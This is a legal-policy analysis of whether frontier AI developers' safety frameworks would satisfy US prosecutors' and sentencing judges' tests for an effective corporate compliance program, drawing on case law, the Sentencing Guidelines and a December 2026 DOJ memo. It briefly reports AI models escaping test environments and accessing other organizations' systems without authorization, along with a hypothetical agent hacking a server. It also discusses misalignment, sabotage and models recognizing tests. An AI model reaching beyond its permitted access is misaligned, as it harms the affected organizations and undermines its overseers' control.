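# Whether Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Would Count as Effective Compliance Programs in a Prosecution

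## Corporate criminal liability and frontier safety frameworks

Under US federal law, prosecutors can charge a company with a crime, settle with it or take it to trial, much as they would a person. When they decide how harshly to treat the company, they consider its compliance program, meaning the policies, training, controls and reporting lines it uses to try to prevent and detect crime by its own people. Judges also consider the program at sentencing. A program that meets the standard in the US Sentencing Guidelines, the starting point for federal sentences, counts as "effective" and can earn the company leniency.

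Developers of the most capable AI models have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from those models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework.

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced a nine-page guidance memo on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", its name for advanced AI. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, the department wrote that the memo creates no new legal obligations and that the same long-standing rules, which are more than a century old, apply to AI as to any other product.

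### How a company becomes guilty of a crime

A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes its employees' intent to it. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court brought this rule into federal criminal law in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. Older English authorities had held that a corporation could not be indicted. The Court sided with a later treatise writer, who reasoned that because a corporation acts only through its officers and agents, their motives and intentions are the corporation's as much as their acts are.

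This means a prosecutor must start with a human being. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on generative AI, explains that most crimes consist of a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. For most ordinary federal crimes, the person must have acted "knowingly", meaning they were aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. In some regulated areas, including export controls, the person must also have known that the conduct was unlawful. A few offenses require only recklessness or negligence. If a model does harm that nobody at the company intended, foresaw or chose to ignore, there is generally no guilty mind to attribute to the company under respondeat superior. The memo is consistent with this, as Smalley reports that, in the department's view, unplanned AI behavior does not by itself create criminal liability.

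A self-driving car in autonomous mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company or its engineers, but they charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

It is even harder to hold a developer criminally liable for its customers' crimes, because liability for helping someone else commit a crime generally requires intending that the crime succeed. Just Security contrasts two cases. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted the delivery company FedEx for carrying drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings, then dropped the case four days into the trial. It did convict officers of Backpage, a classified advertising site whose staff had edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. A developer that sells a general-purpose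 model to millions of people looks much more like FedEx, which gave the pharmacies the same service as everyone else, than Backpage, which shaped its service around the crime. A developer is more likely to be convicted over a crime by its own staff, such as an employee who lies to a regulator about a test result or a manager who knowingly supplies a model to a buyer barred by export law.

### Why a compliance program is no defense

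A company in that position would want to argue that the employee broke its rules. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation*, Judge Browning (1972) rejected that argument for antitrust crimes. Hotels and other businesses in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions, and it asked the hotels' suppliers to contribute one per cent of their sales to the hotels. The hotels agreed to favor suppliers who paid and to buy less from those who did not, which was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. One of the hotel companies, Western International Hotels, appealed its conviction. Its president testified that such pressure was against company policy. The manager of its Portland hotel and his assistant testified that they had twice told the purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. The agent confirmed this and admitted threatening a supplier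 anyway, out of anger and personal pique.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Western International's conviction even though the hotel's manager had been acquitted. Browning reasoned that companies press their staff for profit, and that under this pressure staff are least likely to take seriously a general instruction to obey antitrust law. If they break the law, the company keeps the gain. He also reasoned that the individual responsible is hard to identify in a large, decentralized business, while the threat of convicting the company gives owners and managers a reason to make employees comply.

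Browning based this reasoning on the Sherman Act, most of which requires no conscious wrongdoing, so it is less certain to apply to crimes that do. He also wrote that a company could not clear itself by giving general instructions "without undertaking to enforce those instructions by means commensurate with the obvious risks." A defense lawyer could argue from this that a company that did enforce them that way might clear itself.

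The Second Circuit, the appeals court whose territory includes New York, did not support that idea in *USA v. Ionia Management* (2009). The case concerned an oil tanker, the *Kriton*, whose engine-room crew pumped oily waste into the sea through a "magic hose" that bypassed the ship's cleaning equipment. The crew falsified the ship's oil records, hid the hose from Coast Guard inspectors and lied to them. A jury convicted Ionia, the company that managed the ship, on all eighteen counts, and the judge fined it $4.9 million. The jury could infer that the crew's conduct benefited the company because the cleaning equipment cost money to run and maintain.

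On appeal, the US Chamber of Commerce and several allied groups asked the court to require prosecutors to prove, as a separate element, that the company lacked effective policies to deter and detect crime. One of the groups, the Washington Legal Foundation, argues in *United States v. Ionia Management S.A* that a company should not be liable for the acts of low-level employees who defied its policy and a robust compliance program. The court refused the request, relying on its own 1989 ruling against the film company Twentieth Century Fox. That ruling held that a compliance program, "however extensive", gives no immunity when employees break the law within the scope of their authority. The court allowed the program to be used at trial only as evidence of whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job.

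*Ionia* was a poor case in which to test the argument. The company never made it, the court addressed it in one paragraph, and overwhelming evidence showed that the ship's chief engineers had ordered the use of the hose, so this was not a case of one sailor defying a good program. But the court relied on precedent that would also apply to a defendant with better facts. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit, so *Hilton Hotels* is more likely than *Ionia* to govern them.

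### Where a program still counts

Even if a compliance program cannot lead to an acquittal, it can affect whether prosecutors bring charges, what form a settlement takes and what sentence follows a conviction.

When deciding whether to charge a company, prosecutors follow the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, a chapter of the department's internal manual. The department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (ECCP, 2024) lists the Criminal Division's questions for applying the part of that chapter about compliance. Prosecutors are to weigh how adequate and effective the program was both at the time of the offense and at the time of the charging decision, so a company whose program was poor when the crime happened has a reason to repair it before they decide. If prosecutors choose not to charge a company they could have charged,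 lawyers call that decision a declination.

Prosecutors and the company may instead negotiate a guilty plea or a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back charges while the company pays and reforms. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes the current rules, which date from March 2026 and cover all corporate crime except antitrust. For companies that do not qualify for a declination or the policy's other set benefits, prosecutors keep discretion over the settlement's form, length, compliance duties and penalty. The ECCP also applies to these negotiations.

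If a company is convicted, the Sentencing Guidelines provide for a lighter sentence if it had an effective compliance program. However, FDA Law Blog's *FIFA Cases Hold Lessons for FDA Regulated Companies* (2021) notes that judges presume against the reduction if someone with substantial authority in the company took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. The Guidelines' fine rules also do not cover every crime. They did not cover the offenses in *Ionia*, and the trial judge set that fine under the general sentencing statutes.

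The program is also only one of several considerations. On 1 October 2026 the department told prosecutors to place great weight on a new list of factors in corporate fraud cases, and Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that threats to national security are among them. That factor could well count against a frontier model developer, even one whose program had earned it credit. Still, Smalley reports that under the December 2026 memo prosecutors may give credit to a program that devotes appropriate attention and resources to AI, even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. Catching a problem early enough to fix and report it can count strongly in the program's favor.

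### What a frontier safety framework contains

Frontier safety frameworks were not originally required by law. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put the first framework into effect on 19 September that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. California law now requires large developers to publish one.

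All twelve documents include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Eight include conditions for halting a model's development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since 8 July 2026. It is the ninth version of the oldest framework and the fifth Anthropic issued in 2026. It covers risks from chemical and biological weapons, from misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend), and from the automation of research. Anthropic sets four thresholds for these risks and describes its own plans for each.

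| Threshold | Ability that triggers it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Keep or improve existing protections: filters on dangerous requests, access controls, attack testing, rewards for finding flaws, security controls |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Standing in for the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses; share ideas for early detection with policymakers |
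| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Enough access, autonomy and capacity for deceit to make sabotage plausible, with lasting effects on the odds of a global catastrophe | Publish an account of the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk |
| Automated research | Replacing or dramatically speeding up large teams of top researchers, for now judged on AI research only | Log and analyze all critical development work; pursue ambitious security research; test models for misalignment; get outside review |

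Developers use evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to decide whether it has reached a threshold. Anthropic defines its threshold for AI research most exactly. That threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models normally gained a factor of 9 in effective scale each year, the doubled rate would be a factor of 81. The other thresholds have no such figure. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and it relies instead on written arguments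 that the risk is low.

Those arguments go into periodic Risk Reports. In the misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes its case through eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

OpenAI used a more conventional design in Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which METR examined in December 2025. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

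Frameworks also contain rules on who makes decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the account of how each kind of harm could occur. Anthropic gives a role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management. Since April 2026, the trust can request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026).

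It is harder to say how firmly a framework binds the company that wrote it. Anthropic (2026) called its framework voluntary when it announced version 3.0 in February 2026, and the new version loosened an earlier commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The company's new safety roadmap consists of public goals against which it will grade itself, and which it describes as less than hard commitments. This approach may be sensible safety policy, but it fits awkwardly with a compliance program, which depends on rules that managers can enforce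 when employees break them.

Anthropic does not present the policy as a complete compliance system. The policy covers "catastrophic risk", by which Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and other work, and handles additional legal requirements in separate documents. A prosecutor would presumably ask for all of those as well. But the policy is the document the public knows and the one Anthropic presents as its account of how it manages danger, and it deals with engineered pandemics and sabotage by AI systems. The prosecutor's test was written to prevent corporate crime, such as employees committing fraud, paying bribes or lying to the government. How much of the policy would satisfy that test is an open question.

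## The test for an effective compliance program

Judges and prosecutors use different versions of the test. A judge sentencing a company applies section 8B2.1 of the Sentencing Guidelines, which lists seven minimum requirements. A prosecutor deciding whether to charge a company starts from three broad questions in the Justice Manual, the department's internal manual, and draws on the more detailed questions in the ECCP. Since 3 December 2026, prosecutors in AI cases have also had the December 2026 memo. These documents overlap so much that a company that did well under one would probably do well under the others. They all concern how well a company prevents and detects crime, so a program that made a company's products very safe could still fail the test.

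### The seven requirements in the Sentencing Guidelines

The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the Guidelines, first issued rules for sentencing companies in 1991. In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress told the Commission to make sure those rules were strong enough to deter and punish crime. The Commission gave compliance programs their own section, 8B2.1, in 2004.

The section begins with two general duties. A company must exercise due diligence, or reasonable care, to prevent and detect crime. It must also promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct and a commitment to obeying the law. The program has to be "generally effective", so failing to prevent or detect one crime does not necessarily disqualify it.

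The Commission then lists seven things a company must do at a minimum:

1. It must set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime. The Commission's commentary defines these as standards of conduct and internal controls that are reasonably capable of making crime less likely. A code of ethics with no controls behind it would fall short.
2. Its governing authority, normally the board of directors, must know what the program contains and how it operates, and must exercise reasonable oversight. At least one senior executive must take overall responsibility. The people who run the program from day to day must have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees.
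3. It must make reasonable efforts to keep people out of positions of substantial authority if it knew, or should have known, that they had broken the law or otherwise acted in ways inconsistent with the program.
4. It must explain the program, through training and other practical means, to directors, executives, employees and, where appropriate, agents. The Commission wrote this before AI agents existed, and "agents" here means outside people and firms that act for the company.
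5. It must take reasonable steps to see that people follow the program, including monitoring and auditing to detect crime, and must periodically evaluate how well the program works. It must also run and publicize a system through which staff can report suspected crimes or ask for guidance without fear of retaliation.
6. It must enforce the program consistently, with incentives for following it and discipline for breaking the law. The discipline must also reach people who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect a crime.
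7. Once it has detected a crime, it must respond appropriately and act to prevent similar crimes, changing the program if necessary.

A company must also periodically assess its risk of crime and adjust its work on all seven points to match. Under the commentary, it must consider how serious each possible crime would be, how likely its line of business makes that crime, and its own history. In one of the Commission's examples, a company whose salespeople have some freedom in how they describe a product's important characteristics must have procedures to prevent and detect fraud.

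An AI developer fits this example well. Its staff tell customers, investors and government agencies how capable and how safe a model is, and most of them cannot check these claims. So the developer would need controls against false statements about its safety tests, in addition to any measures it takes against engineered viruses.

Every company must meet every requirement, but the Commission expects large companies to use more formal procedures and spend more than small ones. Repeated similar misconduct casts doubt on whether a company took reasonable steps. Failing to follow industry practice or the standards in any applicable regulation also counts against a program. The industry-practice rule could matter a good deal to frontier developers, because their industry's practice is only a few years old and consists largely of their own promises.

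### The prosecutors' three questions

Prosecutors have more discretion than the Guidelines give a judge. The Justice Manual has no formula for scoring a program. Prosecutors ask whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and power for it to function, and whether it works in practice. They are also supposed to find out whether it is only a "paper program" that exists in documents but changes little about how people work.

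The ECCP sorts its detailed questions into twelve topics. Under design, prosecutors look at the company's risk assessment, policies, training, reporting channels, handling of outside business partners, and checks on companies it acquires. To judge whether the program is adequately resourced and applied in good faith, they examine the commitment of senior and middle managers, the independence and budget of compliance staff, and how the company uses pay and discipline. To judge whether the program works, they consider how the company tests and improves it, how it investigates misconduct, and whether it finds and fixes the underlying causes.

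According to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*, Marnee Rand of the Justice Department told a conference in March 2026 that a company should start improving its program as soon as the facts emerge and it understands the root cause, and that waiting until settlement talks is too late. The Corporate Enforcement Policy has similar standards for companies seeking leniency. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* summarizes them as root-cause analysis, an effective risk-based program, discipline and the retention of business records.

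### The AI questions of September 2024

The Criminal Division added questions about AI to the ECCP on 23 September 2024, in a fifth edition that replaced the one from March 2023 (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update*, 2024). In the basic inquiry, which Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024) quotes, prosecutors consider what technology a company and its employees use to do business, whether the company has assessed the risks of using it, and whether it has taken appropriate steps to deal with them.

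More specifically, prosecutors ask how the company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, and whether it manages AI risks as part of its wider risk management or leaves them to a separate group. They ask how it guards against deliberate or reckless misuse, including by insiders. They also ask what controls limit the technology to its intended purposes, what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess it, and how quickly the company can detect and correct an AI decision that conflicts with the company's values.

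One of the 2024 additions is less obviously about AI but could be a problem for an AI developer. Prosecutors compare the technology and resources a company uses to find market opportunities with those it uses to detect and reduce risk. If a developer gives its researchers thousands of AI agents but its compliance staff only basic spreadsheet software, a prosecutor could reasonably infer that the company gives compliance a lower priority than research.

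The ECCP defines AI broadly. As Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Compliance Guidance Including AI and Whistleblower Reporting* notes, the Criminal Division borrowed its definition from a March 2024 memo by the White House budget office. But its questions about AI mostly concern companies that use AI in their business or compliance department, such as a bank that screens payments with it. They are much less relevant to a company that builds a general-purpose model and sells access to millions of strangers. A prosecutor could still apply them to a developer, since selling models is the developer's business, but would have to adapt them.

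The Criminal Division does not appear to have revised the ECCP since then. Mondaq describes the September 2024 edition as still guiding assessments in 2026. The December 2026 memo supplements that edition.

Different prosecutors might now use the test. In 2026 the Justice Department set up a Fraud Division and ordered more than 150 prosecutors transferred to it from the Criminal Division, according to *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves And What It Doesn't* (Day, Feagles and Vrestona, 2026). A rule published on 18 August makes the division responsible for investigating and prosecuting fraud against taxpayer money and taxpayer-funded programs, with catchall provisions that let its remit grow. The division could plausibly handle a case against a developer that lied about a model's safety to win a federal contract.

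Because the ECCP is a Criminal Division document, the transfer might have left some doubt about whether those prosecutors should still use it. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that the new division should follow the department's broader policies on corporate enforcement, so the Justice Manual's three questions apply there too. The December 2026 memo, which went to the whole department, gives prosecutors in AI cases a further reason to consult the ECCP.

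### Who issued the December 2026 memo and whom it covers

Attorney General Todd Blanche issued the memo to the heads of all the department's components and to the US attorneys, who run its regional offices. The memo supplements both the compliance section of the Justice Manual and the ECCP (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*).

Blanche issued it in coordination with the department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which the department had created by early November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the task force also leads AI prosecutions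 and is absorbing the unit that sues states over their AI laws.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and under the Sentencing Commission's commentary, ignoring an applicable regulation weakens a company's claim to have an effective compliance program. But the task force that leads AI prosecutions will also include lawyers whose job is to challenge state AI laws, and it is unclear how much credit they would give a company for obeying those laws.

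The department takes the term "Super Intelligence" from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to use the term in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Despite the new name, the memo covers much more than the most powerful models. Robinson points out that a footnote ties the term to an existing statutory definition of AI, along with the technology's rapidly advancing capabilities. The statute covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Software that predicts which customers will pay late would probably count.

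The memo applies to companies that develop, deploy or use such systems. A frontier developer does all three, since it trains models, sells access to them and has its own staff use them for coding and research. Much of the memo concerns what a company lets its AI do on the company's behalf. Those parts fit a developer's internal use of its models better than they fit crimes by its customers. The developer has less control over those crimes and is harder to convict for them.

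### What the company allowed its AI agents to do

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as email, a web browser or a company's accounting software. When a company delegates work to one, prosecutors are to examine what the company permitted, who was responsible for oversight and whether the controls were reasonable given the risks of that work. Smalley adds that companies should be ready to explain what tools they use to track and reduce risks, and how management learns about and responds to incidents.

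Blanche warned that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that a program is effective. Robinson imagines an agent that reprices a supply contract, emails the other company and books the order overnight, with no employee involved. Limiting the agent's permissions is useful, but an agent allowed to send email and change prices could send either an honest offer or a proposal to fix prices. Permissions control which tools the agent can use, but whether an email is legal depends on what the agent writes and to whom.

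An instruction to obey the law is meant to cover that gap, but it works only if the agent recognizes the legal problem and then follows the instruction. The company needs a way to check whether the agent did both. It could test the agent on cases where breaking the law would help it finish the task, require a person to approve certain kinds of message, or review a sample of the agent's emails. It should also put someone in charge of acting on any problems it finds.

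Judge Browning made much the same point about people in *Hilton Hotels*, where the purchasing agent ignored his manager's instructions. The reasons are different when an AI agent doesn't follow an instruction, but a company that gives the order and never checks whether it was followed is in the same position.

Technical limits can fail too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to ask for evidence that a control works, even when the company can show that it had one.

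The warning probably also applies to how a frontier developer trains its models. Training a model to refuse illegal requests does more than writing "follow the law" in its instructions, but a prosecutor could still ask how the company knows the training worked. Under Blanche's wording, such measures could earn some credit as part of a larger program.

### Records that show what the AI did

Prosecutors are also to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what happened. That account has to cover what the AI system did as well as the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of the people involved. Robinson reports that the memo's sample questions include whether independent personnel could reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve the evidence once an investigation begins.

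This can be hard because the records may be spread across several systems. In the supply-contract example, the employee's instructions might be in a chat log, the agent's email on a mail server, the new price in an accounting system, and the model's output in the model provider's records. If the provider deletes its copy after a month and the accounting system records only that "the system" changed the price, an investigator may never learn why the agent acted. The question about independent personnel makes the standard even stricter, because it is not enough that the engineer who built the agent could explain what happened from memory.

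Blanche singled out zero data retention, a common practice in which a model provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. Companies can have good reasons for it, such as protecting personal data or trade secrets. The memo does not forbid it, but prosecutors are to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the work and whether the company kept other evidence. A company could easily justify the practice for drafting advertisements, but would need a stronger justification for an agent with authority to move money, probably including its own logs. Robinson considers it an open question how prosecutors will treat companies that limit retention to comply with privacy laws.

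Frontier developers provide models to customers and also use them internally. As providers, they may have no record of what a customer's agent did, so the customer has to keep its own. When their own staff use the models, the developers control the records and cannot blame an outside provider for gaps.

### Monitoring, outside testing and the White House accord

Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, announced the memo for the Department of Justice. He said companies can better protect the public when they "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". He was summarizing good practice, but the memo itself does not require any particular testing method, and a company would not automatically fail for lacking an outside tester.

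The memo does, however, refer to a document that calls for outside testing. On 29 September 2026, the day Trump changed the government's name for AI, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

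- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
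- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes identified problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

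The accord may still carry some weight in a criminal case. Robinson notes that the memo describes it as informative, and Smalley reports that the memo cites it while calling for rigorous internal controls and quick detection and repair of problems. A prosecutor could present the four layers to a sentencing judge as industry practice, since under the Sentencing Commission's commentary, failure to follow industry practice counts against a company. The defense could fairly reply that a short pledge from September 2026 describes companies' hopes more than their existing practice. That argument would weaken with time, and it would be awkward for a company whose chief executive had signed the pledge.

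Following the accord would still not be enough to pass the test. The four layers cover monitoring, auditing, board oversight and correction, but not the staff training, confidential reporting, discipline and vetting of people in authority that section 8B2.1 requires. They also focus on what models might do, but a company's employees can commit fraud without using a model.

Blanche also wants prosecutors to consider how well a company's leaders understand the risks of AI and whether they have put appropriate controls in place. Section 8B2.1 already requires the board to understand the compliance program. The memo goes further, because directors could understand the company's ethics hotline and training courses without knowing that its AI agents can spend money or reach the open internet. Directors who had never asked what the agents can do would have trouble showing that they understood the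 risks.

### What the memo leaves unchanged

The department will not act as a general regulator of AI, and the task force may revise the guidance as the technology and the facts of cases change. The memo adds no legal obligations, so a developer could ignore every question in it without breaking any law. But a developer that did so would have little to show prosecutors if it later had to ask them for leniency.

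The definition of each crime also stays the same. Robinson quotes the memo: "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense." A model's unexpected behavior therefore still does not by itself make anyone guilty, but handing a task to a model does not shield the company or its staff either. For some offenses, prosecutors can prove a guilty mind by showing willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one believes is probably true.

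If an agent breaks into another company's server during a safety test, and nobody at the developer intended or expected it, the break-in alone would not make the developer guilty of computer hacking. Suppose instead that a manager had strong reason to think agents were doing this regularly, told staff to stop checking the logs so that nobody would have to know, and kept the tests running. Even though the agent behaved identically, the manager's beliefs and actions would give prosecutors a much better argument for willful blindness, at least if the hacking statute they chose allowed it.

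Under most statutes, a deficient compliance program does not by itself prove a guilty mind or any other element of the crime. The memo mentions limited exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to run programs against money laundering, so a bad enough program can itself be a violation. A weak frontier safety framework would not by itself be a federal crime, because the accord is voluntary and the California requirement is state law.

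A company that escapes prosecution may still face a civil case under the False Claims Act, whose civil provisions the memo cites in a footnote. The government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, can recover money from those who knowingly submit false claims for federal payment. "Knowingly" is broader there than in most criminal law and includes reckless disregard for the truth. A developer that was careless about the safety assurances it gave a federal customer could therefore be at greater risk of civil liability under the act than of prosecution.

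The memo accepts that an effective program can fail to prevent a crime, which is consistent with the Sentencing Commission's standard of general effectiveness. A developer could therefore earn credit for a monitoring system that caught an employee's illegal sale of a model within a day, even though the sale went through. The developer would have a much weaker case if it first learned of the sale from a newspaper.

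But prosecutors do not have to give this credit. The memo contains no passing score and no guarantee that a company with certain controls will avoid charges. In the Department of Justice announcement, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward described the guidance as a way to make the department's assessments more predictable. Companies can learn from the guidance which questions to prepare for, but they still have to guess how good their answers need to be.

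### A checklist for frontier safety frameworks

The Guidelines, the ECCP and the December 2026 memo together give eleven elements to look for at a frontier developer. A judge applying section 8B2.1 must find that the developer met every requirement in that section, so a developer with excellent model testing but no system for reporting crimes would fail. A prosecutor can weigh strengths against weaknesses and could reasonably give the same developer partial credit.

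| Element | What the developer would have to show | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | It regularly works out which crimes its business and its AI make likely, and adjusts its controls to match | Guidelines, ECCP |
| Standards and controls | It has written rules backed by working controls, including limits on what AI agents may do | Guidelines, ECCP, memo |
| Board and leadership | Directors and executives understand both the program and the risks of AI, and oversee them | Guidelines, ECCP, memo |
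| Authority of compliance staff | Those who run the program have enough money, power and direct access to the board | Guidelines, ECCP |
| People in authority | It makes reasonable efforts to keep known wrongdoers out of powerful positions | Guidelines |
| Training | Directors, staff and outside representatives learn the rules that apply to their work | Guidelines, ECCP |
| Reporting channels | Staff can report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation, and someone investigates | Guidelines, ECCP |
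| Incentives and discipline | It rewards compliance and punishes both violations and failures to prevent them | Guidelines, ECCP |
| Monitoring and testing | It checks that people and AI systems behave as intended, preferably with independent testing | Guidelines, ECCP, memo |
| Records | Independent personnel could reconstruct what people and AI systems did | Memo |
| Response and correction | It finds the causes of misconduct, fixes them and changes the program where necessary | Guidelines, ECCP, memo |

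## Risk assessment: catastrophic harms and ordinary crimes

A compliance program should start by assessing which crimes the company's people are likely to commit. In their frameworks, frontier developers instead assess how much damage their models could do, and they consider only damage on a very large scale. These assessments cover some of the crimes prosecutors might charge a developer with, but miss most of the more likely ones. Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have made the frameworks somewhat more like compliance programs, mainly by penalizing companies that ignore or lie about them.

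### What the developers assess

METR lists the risks that each framework covered in December 2025. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, covered similar risks, as well as nuclear and radiological weapons, misaligned models and "harmful manipulation", which means influencing people's beliefs and behavior at a scale that does severe harm. Anthropic's framework at the time covered weapons, automated research and cyberattacks. The version in force since July 2026 has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although its threshold for misaligned AI could apply to a model that sabotaged its developer's systems.

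Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot that helped a thousand customers cheat on their taxes would fall far below that threshold.

The thresholds also measure how much a model adds to what people could already do. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, such as search engines.

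This is a sensible way to decide which models need stronger safeguards, but criminal law does not judge helpers this way. Someone who wants a burglary to succeed and draws the burglar a map of the house can be guilty of aiding the burglary, even if the burglar could easily have found another map. Guilt depends largely on what the helper knew and intended, which capability thresholds do not measure. Whether a model crosses the thresholds therefore does not determine whether anyone at the company has committed a crime with it.

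### Four possible charges

Plausible charges against a developer include computer intrusion, aiding a user's crime, fraud and export violations. The frameworks are relevant to all four but cover none completely.

| Possible charge | What the developer's staff might do | What the frameworks cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | Knowingly let a model break into another organization's systems | Hacking ability at OpenAI and Google DeepMind; sabotage by misaligned models at Anthropic | Break-ins too small to count as severe harm |
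| Aiding a user's crime | Deliberately help a user who is planning a crime | Weapons of mass destruction; at some developers, major cyberattacks | Shootings, scams, stalking and most other crimes |
| Fraud | Lie to customers, investors or the government about what a model can do or how safe it is | Some public reporting of test results and risks | Controls on sales claims, financial statements and bids for government contracts |
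| Export violations | Knowingly supply technology to a barred buyer | Security against theft of the model | Checks on who the buyers are and what they will do with it |

The overlap is greatest for hacking. A developer that tests how well its model can break into computers, and then restricts access to that ability, makes its staff or customers less likely to commit a crime with the model. But one unauthorized entry into one server can be enough for a hacking charge, and a developer that looked only for attacks causing billions of dollars in damage could miss it.

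Whether an export is legal depends on who receives the technology, where they are and how they plan to use it. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include security for model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Such security helps against spies and outside hackers, but does much less to stop a sales manager who has permission to send the files and knowingly sends them to a barred customer. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so staff could break the law without sending anything abroad.

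Safety frameworks are least suited to fraud, because testing a model's abilities will not reveal that a finance director is inflating revenue, or that a salesperson has told a federal agency that a model passed a test it failed. The developer would need ordinary controls for this, such as having someone outside the sales team check safety claims before they go to a customer.

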